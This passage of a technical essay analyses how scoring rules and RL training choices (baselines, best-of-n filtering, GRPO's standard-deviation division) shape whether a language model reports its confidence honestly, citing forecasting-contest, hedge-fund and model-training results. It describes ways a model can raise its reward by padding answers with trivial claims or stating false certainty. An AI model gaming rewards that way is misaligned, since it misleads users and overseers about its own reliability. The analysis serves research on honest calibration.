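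A test can also measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, by taking the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues report for prompts with no scoring rule, this share is about 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini had the higher accuracy. But the measure doesn't penalize a model for withholding answers it knows, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

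## Who is paid for knowing nothing, and who for finding out?

A proper scoring rule that never gives negative rewards has to reward forecasters who know nothing, because otherwise it could not reward anyone. Forecasters who do research get more, but only slightly more under the usual rules. The rules that reward research most reveal the least about a forecaster's exact belief.

### The subsidy and the information gain

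Suppose a forecaster starts with belief q about a yes-or-no event and can do research before reporting. The forecaster can't predict which way the research will move the belief, so the possible new beliefs p average out to q. An honest report without research earns G(q) on average. With research, the expected reward is

average of G(p) = G(q) + [average of G(p) − G(q)].

The first term, G(q), is the *subsidy*, which the forecaster gets without learning anything. The term in brackets is the *information gain*, which is positive only if the curve G bends somewhere between the possible new beliefs.

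Under the Brier rule with payments from 0 to 1, the subsidy at a belief of 50% is 0.75. The information gain equals the variance of the new belief, so research that is equally likely to move the belief to 40% or 60% adds only 0.01 to the expected payment. A V-shaped rule that pays 1 for naming the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise has a subsidy of 0.5, and the same research adds 0.1.

Research lowers a model's reward only if the developer deducts something for it, for example for each web search. If the deduction is 0.02 per search and a search would move the model's belief from 50% to either 40% or 60%, searching raises the model's expected reward after the deduction under the V-shaped rule but not under the Brier rule.

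Research can also lead a model to a better answer, and other parts of the reward may already encourage that. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options, and research would make it 90% sure of one of them. On average, the research would raise a right-or-wrong reward by 0.65, the rescaled sum of the Brier and right-or-wrong rewards by 0.37, and the Brier reward alone by 0.10. A small information gain is therefore mainly a problem when research checks an answer the model already has.

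No one-sided rule can remove the subsidy. Someone with belief q who reports any c earns at least q · f(c) on average, because the payment for a wrong answer can't be negative. If honesty is best, q · f(c) is at most G(q). So if G(q) were zero at some belief strictly between 0 and 1, every f(c) would be zero, and by the same argument so would every g(c).

The argument also limits the information gain. If the subsidy at a belief of 50% is S, no report can pay more than 2S, so a forecaster whose belief moves to 60% expects at most 0.6 × 2S = 1.2S. Research that moves the belief from 50% to 40% or 60% can therefore raise expected pay by at most a fifth of the subsidy. The V-shaped rule reaches this limit, while the gain under the Brier rule is 1/75 of the subsidy.

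### When taking part is free

A subsidy does no harm if the developer chooses the questions, since everyone who answers them receives it, but it changes behaviour when participants decide how many to answer.

In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus argued about its points rule. *Mantic Monday*, a column in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, reports that the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo accepted that the rule was proper but objected that it gave users the wrong incentives about whether to forecast and how much effort to make. On many questions, users gained points even with the worst possible forecast, so someone who spent a second picking a random number on each of a thousand questions would get more points than someone who spent an hour researching one. On PredictIt, a real-money market, users profit only by doing better than the existing price.

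Metaculus' founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, so it deliberately gives users a small average gain for taking part. Users still earn more by being right. Anyone who wants easy points does best by copying the site's current forecast, which leaves that forecast unchanged.

The Brier rule illustrates both sides of the argument, although Metaculus used a different formula. Over 1,000 questions, random numbers between 0% and 100% earn about 667 points, and reports of 50% earn 750. If the existing forecast is 35.8% on every question and is well calibrated, copying it earns about 770. Lazy users therefore have a reason to copy the forecast instead of spoiling it, but an hour of research on one question still earns at most 1 point. Copying also makes a forecast look better supported than it is, because a thousand users who copy 35.8%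 seem to agree on it. Aguirre's defence suits a site that mainly wants forecasts, but not one that wants to rank forecasters by skill.

A model that writes a long answer can choose how many claims to make. Suppose a developer asks for a confidence on each claim, scores each confidence from 0 to 1 with the Brier rule, and adds up the scores. A useful claim that the model is 70% sure of earns 0.79 on average. "Paris is in France", stated at 100%, earns 1, and so does "Paris is in Spain", stated at 0%. The model can therefore raise its reward by adding trivial claims.

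Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem. If an answer has ten claims that score 0.79 each, adding ten trivial claims that score 1 each raises the average to 0.895. Deleting uncertain claims raises it too. Subtracting a fixed amount for each claim can make things worse. If that amount is 0.9, a trivial claim still adds 0.1 to the total, but a useful claim that scored 0.79 now lowers it by 0.11.

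The developer could instead reward improvement over a baseline, such as the probability that a weaker model gives the claim. Under the Brier rule, a claim with belief p and baseline q then earns (p − q)² on average. Moving a claim from 99% to 100% earns an average of 0.0001, while moving one from 30% to 70% earns 0.16. If the second claim turns out false, however, it scores −0.40. Adding 1 to every claim's score would remove the negative scores but reward padding again.

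One solution is to fix the list of points an answer must cover, score only those, and add the offset once for each point on the list. Extra claims then earn nothing. Under the other schemes, how strongly training would push a model to pad its answers also depends on the model's starting behaviour, because training can reward trivial claims only if the model sometimes makes them.

### Can a contract turn away people who know nothing?

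Charging for bad forecasts often fails to discourage ignorant participants. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, consider an employer who wants to know the probability of an event and an expert who claims to know it. The contract sets a payment, possibly negative, for each combination of report and outcome. They prove that if an informed expert would accept the contract whatever the probability turned out to be, an ignorant expert would accept it too.

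The informed expert might arrive at belief q and would accept the contract then, so G(q) can't be negative. An ignorant expert with a definite belief q therefore accepts it too. Olszewski and Sandroni prove the result for a much more cautious expert, who has no idea of the probability and accepts only if the expected payoff is acceptable whichever outcome occurs.

That person can get the necessary guarantee by choosing a report at random. Under one of their example contracts, an expert who reports 50% gains 1.35 if the event happens and loses 1.15 if it doesn't. An expert who reports 49% loses 1.14 if it happens and gains 1.34 if it doesn't. Either report alone is risky, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average gain of about 0.1 whether or not the event happens.

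The general proof treats the contract as a game in which nature picks the probability and the expert picks the report. For every probability nature might pick, some report has an acceptable expected payoff. The minimax theorem then guarantees that some random mixture of reports has an acceptable expected payoff whatever nature picks. Olszewski and Sandroni extend the result to endless sequences of events, so as long as the payments have limits, a longer track record doesn't help the employer.

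The proof assumes that an informed expert might hold any belief at all. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, show that screening can work without this assumption if the set of beliefs an informed expert might hold meets certain conditions related to convexity. They also argue that if those conditions fail, the expert may have nothing valuable to tell the employer.

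For example, suppose everyone starts at 50% and real research always ends at 20% or 80%. An employer can pay 0.2 minus the Brier score. An informed expert who reports 80% gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.44 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.04. An ignorant expert loses 0.05 by reporting 50%, and more on average by reporting anything else, so they turn the contract down. If research sometimes confirmed the 50%, an informed expert would lose 0.05 in those cases too. The contract works only because some payments are negative, so a one-sided reward can't achieve the same result.

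Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, compare two experts instead. Each receives their own Brier-type reward minus the other's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert always expects at least the bonus. If the bonus is small enough, an uninformed expert who fears that the other is informed faces an expected loss in the worst case.

Suppose an ignorant expert thinks the true probability could be 20% or 80%. An expert who reports 50% against an informed rival loses 0.09 on average, so the bonus must be below 0.09 to deter this expert. That is a quarter of the squared gap between the two probabilities. The bonus in Barreras and Riascos' proof is half the squared gap, which is too large. Barreras and Riascos also acknowledge that two ignorant experts who give the same forecast both collect the bonus. That would be a serious weakness if a developer compared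 two copies of the same model, because they are likely to make the same guess.

Fund managers have an even easier way to profit from one-sided pay, because they can choose their own gambles. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a hypothetical manager called Oz, who has no skill and $100 million of other people's money. Oz sells about 111 options for $100,000 each. Each option pays its buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens that year. Oz puts all the money into government bills that earn 4%.

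Nine times out of ten, the event doesn't happen and the fund grows to about $115.5 million. Otherwise Oz pays the buyers $111 million, and the investors keep about $4.5 million. Oz charges a common fee of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%. The chance of five good years in a row is 59%, and Oz's expected fees over the five years are more than $19 million. Investors watching the returns would think Oz was a brilliant manager until the fund collapsed.

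Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager who can sell such options at a fair price can imitate any record of high returns with a known probability. The imitator has a 1/1.1⁵, or 62%, chance of beating the benchmark by 10% a year for five years. If fees are never negative, the imitator's expected fees are at least 62% of what a manager who reliably achieved those returns would earn. They warn that imitators could flood the industry, since starting a fund costs little compared with these fees.

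*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the published version of Foster and Young's work, finds that postponing bonuses or taking them back after later losses still leaves room for gaming unless investors can also see what the manager is doing. No pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled from unskilled managers. They add that gaming remains substantial even with outright penalties for poor performance.

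### Stakes and running balances

A participant can start with a stake and lose part of it after a bad forecast. If the stake is the participant's own money, this is a contract with penalties, so the screening results still apply. Such a contract also excludes informed people who can't afford the stake.

If the developer provides the stake, the participant again receives a subsidy, but only once instead of for every question. Suppose each score is 0.25 minus the Brier score, so a 50% report always scores zero. Someone who knows nothing can report 50% every time and keep the whole stake, but gains nothing by answering more questions. In model training, a developer could provide such a stake by adding one fixed amount to the reward for each response, however many claims it contains.

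The stake must cover the forecaster's possible losses, which reach 0.75 on a single question if the forecaster claims certainty and is wrong. A stake of 0.11 covers only reports between 40% and 60%, and a stake of 0.75 spread equally over ten questions covers only reports between 43% and 57%. A forecaster with a small stake therefore can't report strong beliefs, like the trader who could afford to move a market only to 63%.

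A running balance avoids this restriction. The program adds up the same positive and negative scores, starting from zero, and pays only when the total reaches a new high. Each payment is the difference between the new high and the previous one, so payments are never negative, and a forecaster's total pay equals the highest balance they have reached.

Someone who believes that every event has a 50% chance can keep the balance at zero by reporting 50%. They could exaggerate and hope for a lucky run, but a report d away from 50% lowers the balance by d² on average. This limits their expected total pay to at most 0.5, whatever they report and however many questions they answer. The average of e^(2 × balance) never rises, so the chance of ever reaching a balance of m is at most e^(−2m). Integrating this bound over every m above zero gives the limit of 0.5.

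Suppose research moves another forecaster's belief to 40% or 60% on each question. If it reports honestly, this forecaster gains 0.01 per question on average, so it expects at least 10 over 1,000 questions. The ordinary Brier reward would pay about 760 to this forecaster and 750 to the ignorant one. The running balance therefore rewards knowledge far more selectively, without any negative payments.

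The scheme doesn't make honesty exactly optimal, but by the same calculation, no pattern of misreporting can raise a forecaster's expected total by more than 0.5, which is negligible over thousands of questions. With only one question, the scheme is the floored Brier reward with k = 0.25, which favours claiming certainty.

The scheme also assumes that participants can't start again. Oz could close a failed fund and open another under a new name. Someone who knows nothing but has 1,000 accounts could claim certainty once with each and expect to make 125.

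Hedge funds already use a similar device, the *high-water mark*, under which a manager earns a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. An updated version of *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) finds that this isn't enough to separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Oz sells options at a fair price, so gambling doesn't lower the fund's average return before fees. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, by contrast, every exaggerated report lowers the balance on average.

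To train a model with a running balance, a developer would have to reward a long series of answers together. The reward would then carry much less information about which answers deserved it.

### Which rule pays best for research?

If the developer knows the forecaster's starting belief and payments must stay between 0 and 1, the best rule for a single piece of research is V-shaped, with its corner at that belief. Li and colleagues prove this for a forecaster who either does the research or doesn't. Liu and Saona's best rule for risk-averse experts has a similar shape. The table shows the information gain for three pieces of research, each with two equally likely results.

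| Belief before research | Belief after research | Brier | Corner at 50% | Corner at the starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% or 60% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 70% or 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 0% or 100% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, a corner at 50% gives no incentive for research, since the forecaster stays on the same side of 50% whatever the research result. With the corner at 80%, the best rule can pay 0.25 for a report above 80% if the event happens, and 1 for a report below 80% if it doesn't. A forecaster who still believes 80% expects 0.2 from either report, so neither guess is better than the other.

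In the first and last rows, the Brier gain is the square of the best possible gain. Li and colleagues prove that it is never smaller, so the Brier rule guarantees c² when the best possible gain is c. A developer who doesn't know the starting belief can't do much better, because no single rule can guarantee more than 32c².

If the event is "this answer is right", the rule with its corner at 80% breaks the best-effort condition, because a model that deliberately answers wrong and reports a confidence below 80% earns the full reward of 1. Adding the condition restricts the slope of the expected-reward curve to between 0 and 1. The best rule for research is then the abstention credit, with the credit equal to the starting belief, which gives an information gain of 0.05 in each of the first two rows.

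Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) use a similar rule in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* for students whose studying might teach them nothing. Suppose a student starts with no idea about a yes-or-no question. Studying costs 0.1 and reveals the answer half the time. The cheapest scheme pays 0.4 for a right answer, 0.2 for admitting that studying revealed nothing and 0 for a wrong answer. A student who studies earns 0.3 on average, or 0.2 after the cost of studying. A student who doesn't study can also get 0.2 by admitting ignorance, which even the cheapest scheme has to reward. More generally, the payments must rise as studying becomes less likely to succeed.

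When one piece of research might settle any of several questions, averaging the scores for each question weakens the incentive to do the research. Li and colleagues, who wanted students to grade one another's work carefully, recommend letting the forecaster choose which question counts. Suppose an assignment has ten yes-or-no items, and reading it carefully gives a student a 10% chance of learning each one. With V-shaped scores averaged over all ten items, reading adds 0.05 to the student's expected score. If the student picks one item to be scored, reading adds about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance of learning at least one. The same method could apply to a long answer with many claims, but the score would reveal little about the claims the model didn't pick.

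Papireddygari and Waggoner remove the upper limit on payments and look for the cheapest rule that makes research worthwhile. That rule also has a corner at the starting belief. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster chooses between a prize paid if the event happens and a prize paid if it doesn't. Before any research, the two prizes have the same expected value.

The lack of a cap matters most for rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and research has a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 10% and otherwise rules the event out. If payments are capped at 1, no payment rule can make this research worth more than about 0.009. If the research costs 0.1, the developer has to offer 11 for correctly predicting the event and about 0.11 for correctly predicting that it won't happen. The expected payment is only 0.21, of which 0.11 is the subsidy. A cap can therefore prevent a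 developer from paying for research even when the expected payment is small.

### Paying for more than the first look

A V-shaped rule gives a strong incentive to start researching but often none to continue. Suppose the corner is at 50% and a first search raises the forecaster's belief to 70%. A second search would move it to 60% or 80%. Both are above the corner, so the second search adds nothing to the expected reward. Under the Brier rule, it would still add 0.01.

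Rewarding research strongly conflicts with eliciting exact reports because a scoring rule's total curvature is limited. The reward for moving away from the starting belief is largest when all the curvature is at that belief, but exact reports require some curvature everywhere. A developer can mix the V-shaped rule, with its corner at 50%, and the Brier rule. The table shows such mixtures for research that moves a belief from 50% to 40% or 60%.

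| Brier share | Subsidy at 50% | Gain from research | Loss from reporting 80% at belief 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.525 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Giving the Brier rule a 10% weight in the reward makes honesty strictly best and keeps most of the incentive for research. That would be enough for an ideal forecaster, but in noisy training, a report that is 10 points more accurate scores just 0.001 higher, which may be too small a difference to have much effect.

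The Brier rule does much better if the developer doesn't know what the research will reveal. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) look for the rule with the largest worst-case gain across many possible kinds of research. They find that when the starting belief could be anything and research changes it only slightly, the Brier rule is the best smooth rule because it has the largest minimum curvature.

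The log score is best in another of their models, in which the forecaster learns about an event from repeated samples, like flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. After about 100 flips, one more flip changes the belief much less if the coin nearly always lands heads than if it is fair. Under the Brier rule, this makes the incentive to observe another flip about 25 times weaker at a belief of 99% than at 50%. The log score's curvature increases near 0% and 100% by just enough to cancel this difference.

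That result doesn't apply directly to one-sided rewards, because Chen and Yu limit only the expected reward for an honest report, which must be between 0 and 1, and not the actual rewards. Under their limit, even the Brier rule can give a penalty of 3 for a confident error, and the penalty under the log score can be arbitrarily large.

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies a forecaster who at first knows nothing about a coin's bias. The forecaster pays a fixed cost for each flip, decides when to stop, and then reports the chance of heads. When each flip costs little, the average error is proportional to the fourth root of that cost. Each extra flip reduces the error less than the one before, so halving the error takes payments 16 times as large.

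They also derive an index that predicts the error under different scoring rules:

∫ (p(1 − p)/G''(p))^(1/4) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1.

A lower index means a smaller error. When both rules pay nothing for a 50% report and pay a perfectly informed forecaster the same amount on average, the log score's index is about 7% lower than the Brier rule's. To meet these conditions, both rules need negative payments, because a one-sided rule that pays nothing for a 50% report can't reward anyone.

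The ranking changes if all payments must stay between 0 and 1. The index is then lowest when the curvature is proportional to (p(1 − p))^(1/5), which is nearly constant over most of the scale. The Brier rule's index is only about 0.3% above that minimum. When research proceeds in many small steps, a developer can therefore use the Brier rule to get exact reports and keep almost all of the incentive to investigate. A V-shaped rule is better when a single check will settle the question and the developer knows the model's belief beforehand.

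## Does the training algorithm keep the incentive intact?

Subtracting an average from the rewards or adding a constant to them keeps the incentive for honesty intact. Keeping only the best-scoring report in a group can destroy it, and so can dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. Both steps are common, and either can teach a model to claim certainty even though the reward itself is proper.

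### How a withheld reward becomes a penalty

Researchers call the small-step adjustment from the first section *policy gradient* training. Its simplest version, REINFORCE, makes each sampled output more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose a model faces many questions on which its belief is 0.7, and it states 70% confidence half the time and 100% the other half. The developer uses a Brier reward that ranges from 0 to 1.

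Suppose a model chooses between an honest report of 70%, which earns 0.79 on average, and a report of 100%, which earns 0.70. No reward is negative, so no sample directly makes its own report less likely. But the probabilities of choosing each report must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. Because of its higher average reward, training reinforces the honest report more strongly, and the model slowly shifts towards it.

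Most programs first subtract a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the average reward. Here the average is 0.745.

| Report and outcome | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, right | 0.91 | +0.165 |
| 70%, wrong | 0.51 | −0.235 |
| 100%, right | 1 | +0.255 |
| 100%, wrong | 0 | −0.745 |

A wrong answer stated at 100% earns zero reward, so without the subtraction it has no effect on the model. The subtraction turns that zero into the largest update in the table, one that makes the answer less likely. A signal that can only withhold reward can therefore still discourage an output, as long as other outputs earn something.

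Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of training. The 70% report now gets an average push of +0.045 and the 100% report gets −0.045, so the difference between them is still 0.09. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the general condition that the baseline must not depend on the output the model sampled. A constant baseline shifts the push on every sample by the same amount, and these shifts cancel out on average because the probabilities always add up to 1.

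*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compares three training methods that estimate the average reward differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several outputs for the same question and subtracts the average reward of the others from each output's reward. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the output it is adjusting. Including that output breaks the condition slightly, but Ye and colleagues prove that this only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of samples in the group, and leaves its direction unchanged. With 16 samples, the expected update is 15/16 as large.

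By the same argument, adding an offset to keep a reward above zero doesn't change the expected update, but it can add a lot of noise if the program doesn't subtract an average. The table shows roughly how many samples the example above needs before the average push towards 70% is twice its standard error.

| Reward | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Brier reward minus the average | 240 |
| Brier reward, nothing subtracted | 1,300 |
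| Brier reward plus 10, nothing subtracted | 228,000 |

In the last case, training pushes the program strongly towards every sample, and the program has to learn from a difference of 0.09 between pushes of about 10.7. Subtracting the average removes any offset and the noise it causes.

Some models produce a probability directly as a number instead of writing it as text. The training program can then calculate how the score changes with that number, so it doesn't need to sample reports. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Narrow Decision Models* for a model that sorts legal documents. They note that when the right answers are known, training directly on a proper score has the same optimum as policy gradient training, without the noise.

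### Old samples

The argument about baselines holds only if the current model produced the samples. Developers often reuse samples from an earlier version or another model, and then the baseline matters.

With fresh samples, a discouraged report appears less often as training proceeds, so the push against it fades. Stored samples don't change, so the push doesn't fade in this way. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that, with rewards of +1 and −1, the simple update drives the model as far as possible from the stored failures. Nothing limits this push, and without safeguards the model's behaviour eventually breaks down.

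One-sided rewards avoid that danger, but the model learns less from them. If the stored samples contain equal numbers of 70% and 100% reports, training on the raw Brier rewards stops once the model states 70% in about 53% of cases (0.79 / (0.79 + 0.70)). Adding 10 to every reward lowers that share to 50.2%, so the model learns almost nothing about which report is better.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) discusses a compromise in which the program subtracts somewhat less than the average score. This strengthens the push towards high-scoring outputs and weakens the push away from low-scoring ones, on the grounds that another model's failures aren't very informative.

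### Training only on accepted samples

*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, shows that imitating accepted answers has the same update direction as REINFORCE if right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and the program subtracts nothing from these rewards. Rejected answers then have no weight in either method.

A developer can also run whole rounds of sampling, filtering or weighting by reward, and imitation. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive what a perfect round does:

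new probability = old probability × expected reward ÷ average reward.

They prove that repeating this leads to the best possible behaviour when the model can represent any mix of outputs. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove a similar result, except that the method finds only the best of the outputs that the starting model sometimes produces. If that model never states 70%, its probability of doing so stays at zero, because the method only multiplies existing probabilities.

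When the model's belief is 0.7, the ratio of 70% reports to 100% reports grows by a factor of 0.79/0.70, or about 1.13, in each round. After 38 rounds, the ratio is about a hundred times what it was at the start. With an offset of 10, the factor falls to 10.79/10.70, or about 1.008, and the same change takes about 550 rounds. The 70% report still comes to dominate, but training is slower because the two rewards are now nearly equal in proportion. If the filter can only keep or discard reports, the developer would have to divide these rewards by 11 to turn them into probabilities, and would keep about 98% of the honest reports and 97% of the exaggerated ones. The smallest offset that prevents negative rewards is therefore best for this kind of training.

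The rewards must be positive, and developers often make them positive by exponentiating them instead of adding an offset. Štrupl and colleagues show that such transformations can change which behaviour is optimal. For example, if the program weights each sample by e raised to the power of its Brier reward, the best report for a model that is 70% confident is about 81%. If the program first multiplies the reward by 3, the best report is about 98%. The exponential increases high rewards more than low ones, so it favours risky reports, much as a floor does.

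Filters also change which questions the model learns from. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which compared GRPO with imitation of correct answers, only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from a mixed set of problems came from hard problems. *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge computer code, found that keeping every correct response made the model overfit to easy examples. Keeping at most five per question raised the model's score from 51.2 to 67.2. A filter based on the Brier reward is less skewed toward easy questions, since it keeps 75% of honest reports when the model's belief is 50% and 91% when it is 90%.

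Filtering out questions that a model always gets wrong can help when training for correctness, but it can undermine the incentive to report confidence honestly. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* found that GRPO's main advantage over simpler methods came from discarding questions on which every sampled response was wrong. If a model gives the same answer each time it tries a question, this filter leaves only correct answers in training, so reporting 100% confidence earns the most reward whatever the model believes.

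### When only the best report counts

A developer might sample several reports for each question and train only on the one with the highest score. This breaks the incentive for honesty, even though it seems like a stricter version of the same filter.

Three samples that give the same answer with confidences of 0%, 70% and 100% are either all right or all wrong. If the answer is right, the 100% report scores highest, with 1 against 0.91 for the 70% report, and if it is wrong, the 0% report scores highest, with 1 against 0.51. The 70% report never scores highest, even though it has the best average when the answer has a 70% chance of being right. This happens under every strictly proper rule, because the reward for a right answer always rises with the stated confidence and the reward for a wrong answer falls.

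If each round of training exactly reproduced the reports it kept, a model with belief 0.7 would soon stop reporting 70%. Its new reports would depend on the size of the group. With groups of two or three, the model ends up always stating 100%. With groups of four, it states 100% about 88% of the time and 0% otherwise. With groups of 16, it states 100% close to 70% of the time and 0% otherwise. Someone could recover this last model's belief by asking it the same question many times and averaging its reports, but no single report would be honest.

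A filter that keeps the top-scoring responses from a whole batch of questions has a similar flaw. *Aletheia* describes the original version of RAFT, an early example, as training on a fixed number of the highest-scoring responses in a batch. If the cutoff falls at a Brier reward of 0.95, a right answer is kept only if the model stated at least 78% confidence, and a wrong one only if it stated at most 22%. If the model believes its answer is 60% likely to be right, the answer has the best chance of being kept when the model states at least 78%.

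Forecasting contests have the same problem when only the winner gets a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and a rival reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report more than 90%, they win if it does happen, which they think has an 80% chance. Real contestants reason like this. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, described modelling what rivals would submit and then searching for the entry most likely to win a prize.

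A contest cannot make honesty strictly best unless it picks the winner partly by chance. With one event and no chance involved, a report can win in only four ways: always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster whose honest report is one of these has no reason to prefer it to the others. Witkowski and colleagues extend this argument to prove the result for any number of events.

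Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. The other forecasters' scores don't depend on a forecaster's own report, so a forecaster can raise their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score. RLOO's baseline leaves the incentive intact for the same reason. The expression in brackets is what RLOO uses to adjust a model.

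The table applies this lottery to the three reports above, for a model with belief 0.7.

| How the program picks one report | 0% kept | 70% kept | 100% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Lottery | 18.5% | 43% | 38.5% |

Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would be simpler, but it can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. In Witkowski and colleagues' counterexample, a forecaster who believes an event has a 50% chance faces a rival who reports 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores 0 and the forecaster wins regardless of their report, so the forecaster's score matters only if the event happens. Reporting 80% instead of 50% raises their chance of winning from about 71% to 74%.

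The lottery rewards accuracy only mildly in large groups. In a group of n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a group of 16 even a perfect report is kept at most one time in eight. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins most often. With enough independent events, the most accurate forecaster then almost always wins, and honesty remains the best strategy if forecasters treat the events as unrelated.

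### Dividing by the standard deviation

When answers earn only 1 or 0, GRPO's division by the standard deviation mostly changes how much weight each question gets. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO still optimizes the chance of a right answer, but on a different scale. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes that scale for large groups. If the model's success rate on a question is s, GRPO optimizes 2 arcsin √s instead of s itself. A small improvement at a success rate of 95% then counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement at 50%. Very hard questions get the same extra weight. The objective is still highest when the success rate is perfect.

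Confidence rewards are different because the division can change which report is best. The model in the earlier example has belief 0.7 and states 70% and 100% equally often. This time, the program compares several reports on the same answer, so the answer is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them.

| Outcome | Chance | 70%, average subtracted | 100%, average subtracted | 70%, after division | 100%, after division |
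|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | −0.045 | +0.045 | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | 30% | +0.255 | −0.255 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | +0.045 | −0.045 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Before the division, reporting 100% earns slightly more than an honest report when the answer is right and much less when it is wrong, so honesty has the higher average reward. The division makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Because the answer is right more often than not, the model then learns to state 100%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so the size of a loss has no effect.

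Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the report that the update favours when groups are large. Let q(k) be the honest probability of outcome k. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's various reports would get if k happened. The new target is

q(k)/(σₖ + ε), divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the honest forecast only if the scores vary by the same amount under every outcome. Otherwise, the division gives too little weight to outcomes under which they vary a lot.

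Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, if the model's reports cluster around a single confidence c, the rewards for wrong answers vary c/(1 − c) times as much as those for right answers. That ratio is what made the rule proper, and dividing each set of rewards by its own standard deviation cancels it. The result is equivalent to the rule in the snow forecast, which rewarded exaggeration.

The target also moves as the model changes. In terms of odds, it is

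p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c).

A model with a belief of 70% that already reports about 70% gets a target of about 84%. Once it reports 84%, the target is about 93%, and after that about 97%. The reports move towards 100% for any belief above 50% and towards 0% for any belief below it.

Changing the scale of the reward doesn't help. Ye and colleagues show that when every report in a group has the same outcome, multiplying the rewards for that outcome by a positive number leaves the divided rewards unchanged, apart from the effect of ε. If a developer made the rewards for wrong answers ten times as large, the best report at belief 0.7 would ordinarily become 19%, but the program would train the model the same way as before.

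### What happened in experiments

Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern in August 2025. They first built a minimal model that only chose a probability between 1% and 99%. They trained it on 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own hidden rate of "yes", and used the log score as the reward. Under standard GRPO, the model learned to report 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below. Without the division, it learned the true rates almost exactly.

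They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on real biology data. The model had to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in human cells. The table gives the expected calibration error (0 is perfect) for both experiments.

| Training method | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
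| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four methods had almost the same accuracy, about 75% on the artificial data and 67% or 68% on the gene data. A developer who checked only whether each forecast was on the correct side of 50% would have missed the problem.

The artificial experiment is good evidence about the cause, because the true probabilities were known and the two versions of GRPO differed only in the division. Bereket and Leskovec also tested *clipping*, a common limit on how far each update can go, as a possible cause and found that it made almost no difference. The gene result may overstate what a careful developer would see, because they tested all the methods at the same late stage of training. GRPO's reward on validation data had started falling early, and a developer watching it would probably have stopped sooner.

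They trained only with the log score. They calculated that the division would favour overconfident reports in a similar way under the Brier score, but they didn't train a model to check. Ye and colleagues ran that test in October 2026 with AlphaBet, their news-searching forecaster, which they trained from the open model GLM-4.5-Air. Some runs used the Brier score and others the log score with a floor, each with and without the division.

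Many of their questions had more than two possible outcomes, so their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. Lower is still better. The model scored 0.731 before training.

| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without | Unusable forecasts with division | Unusable forecasts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
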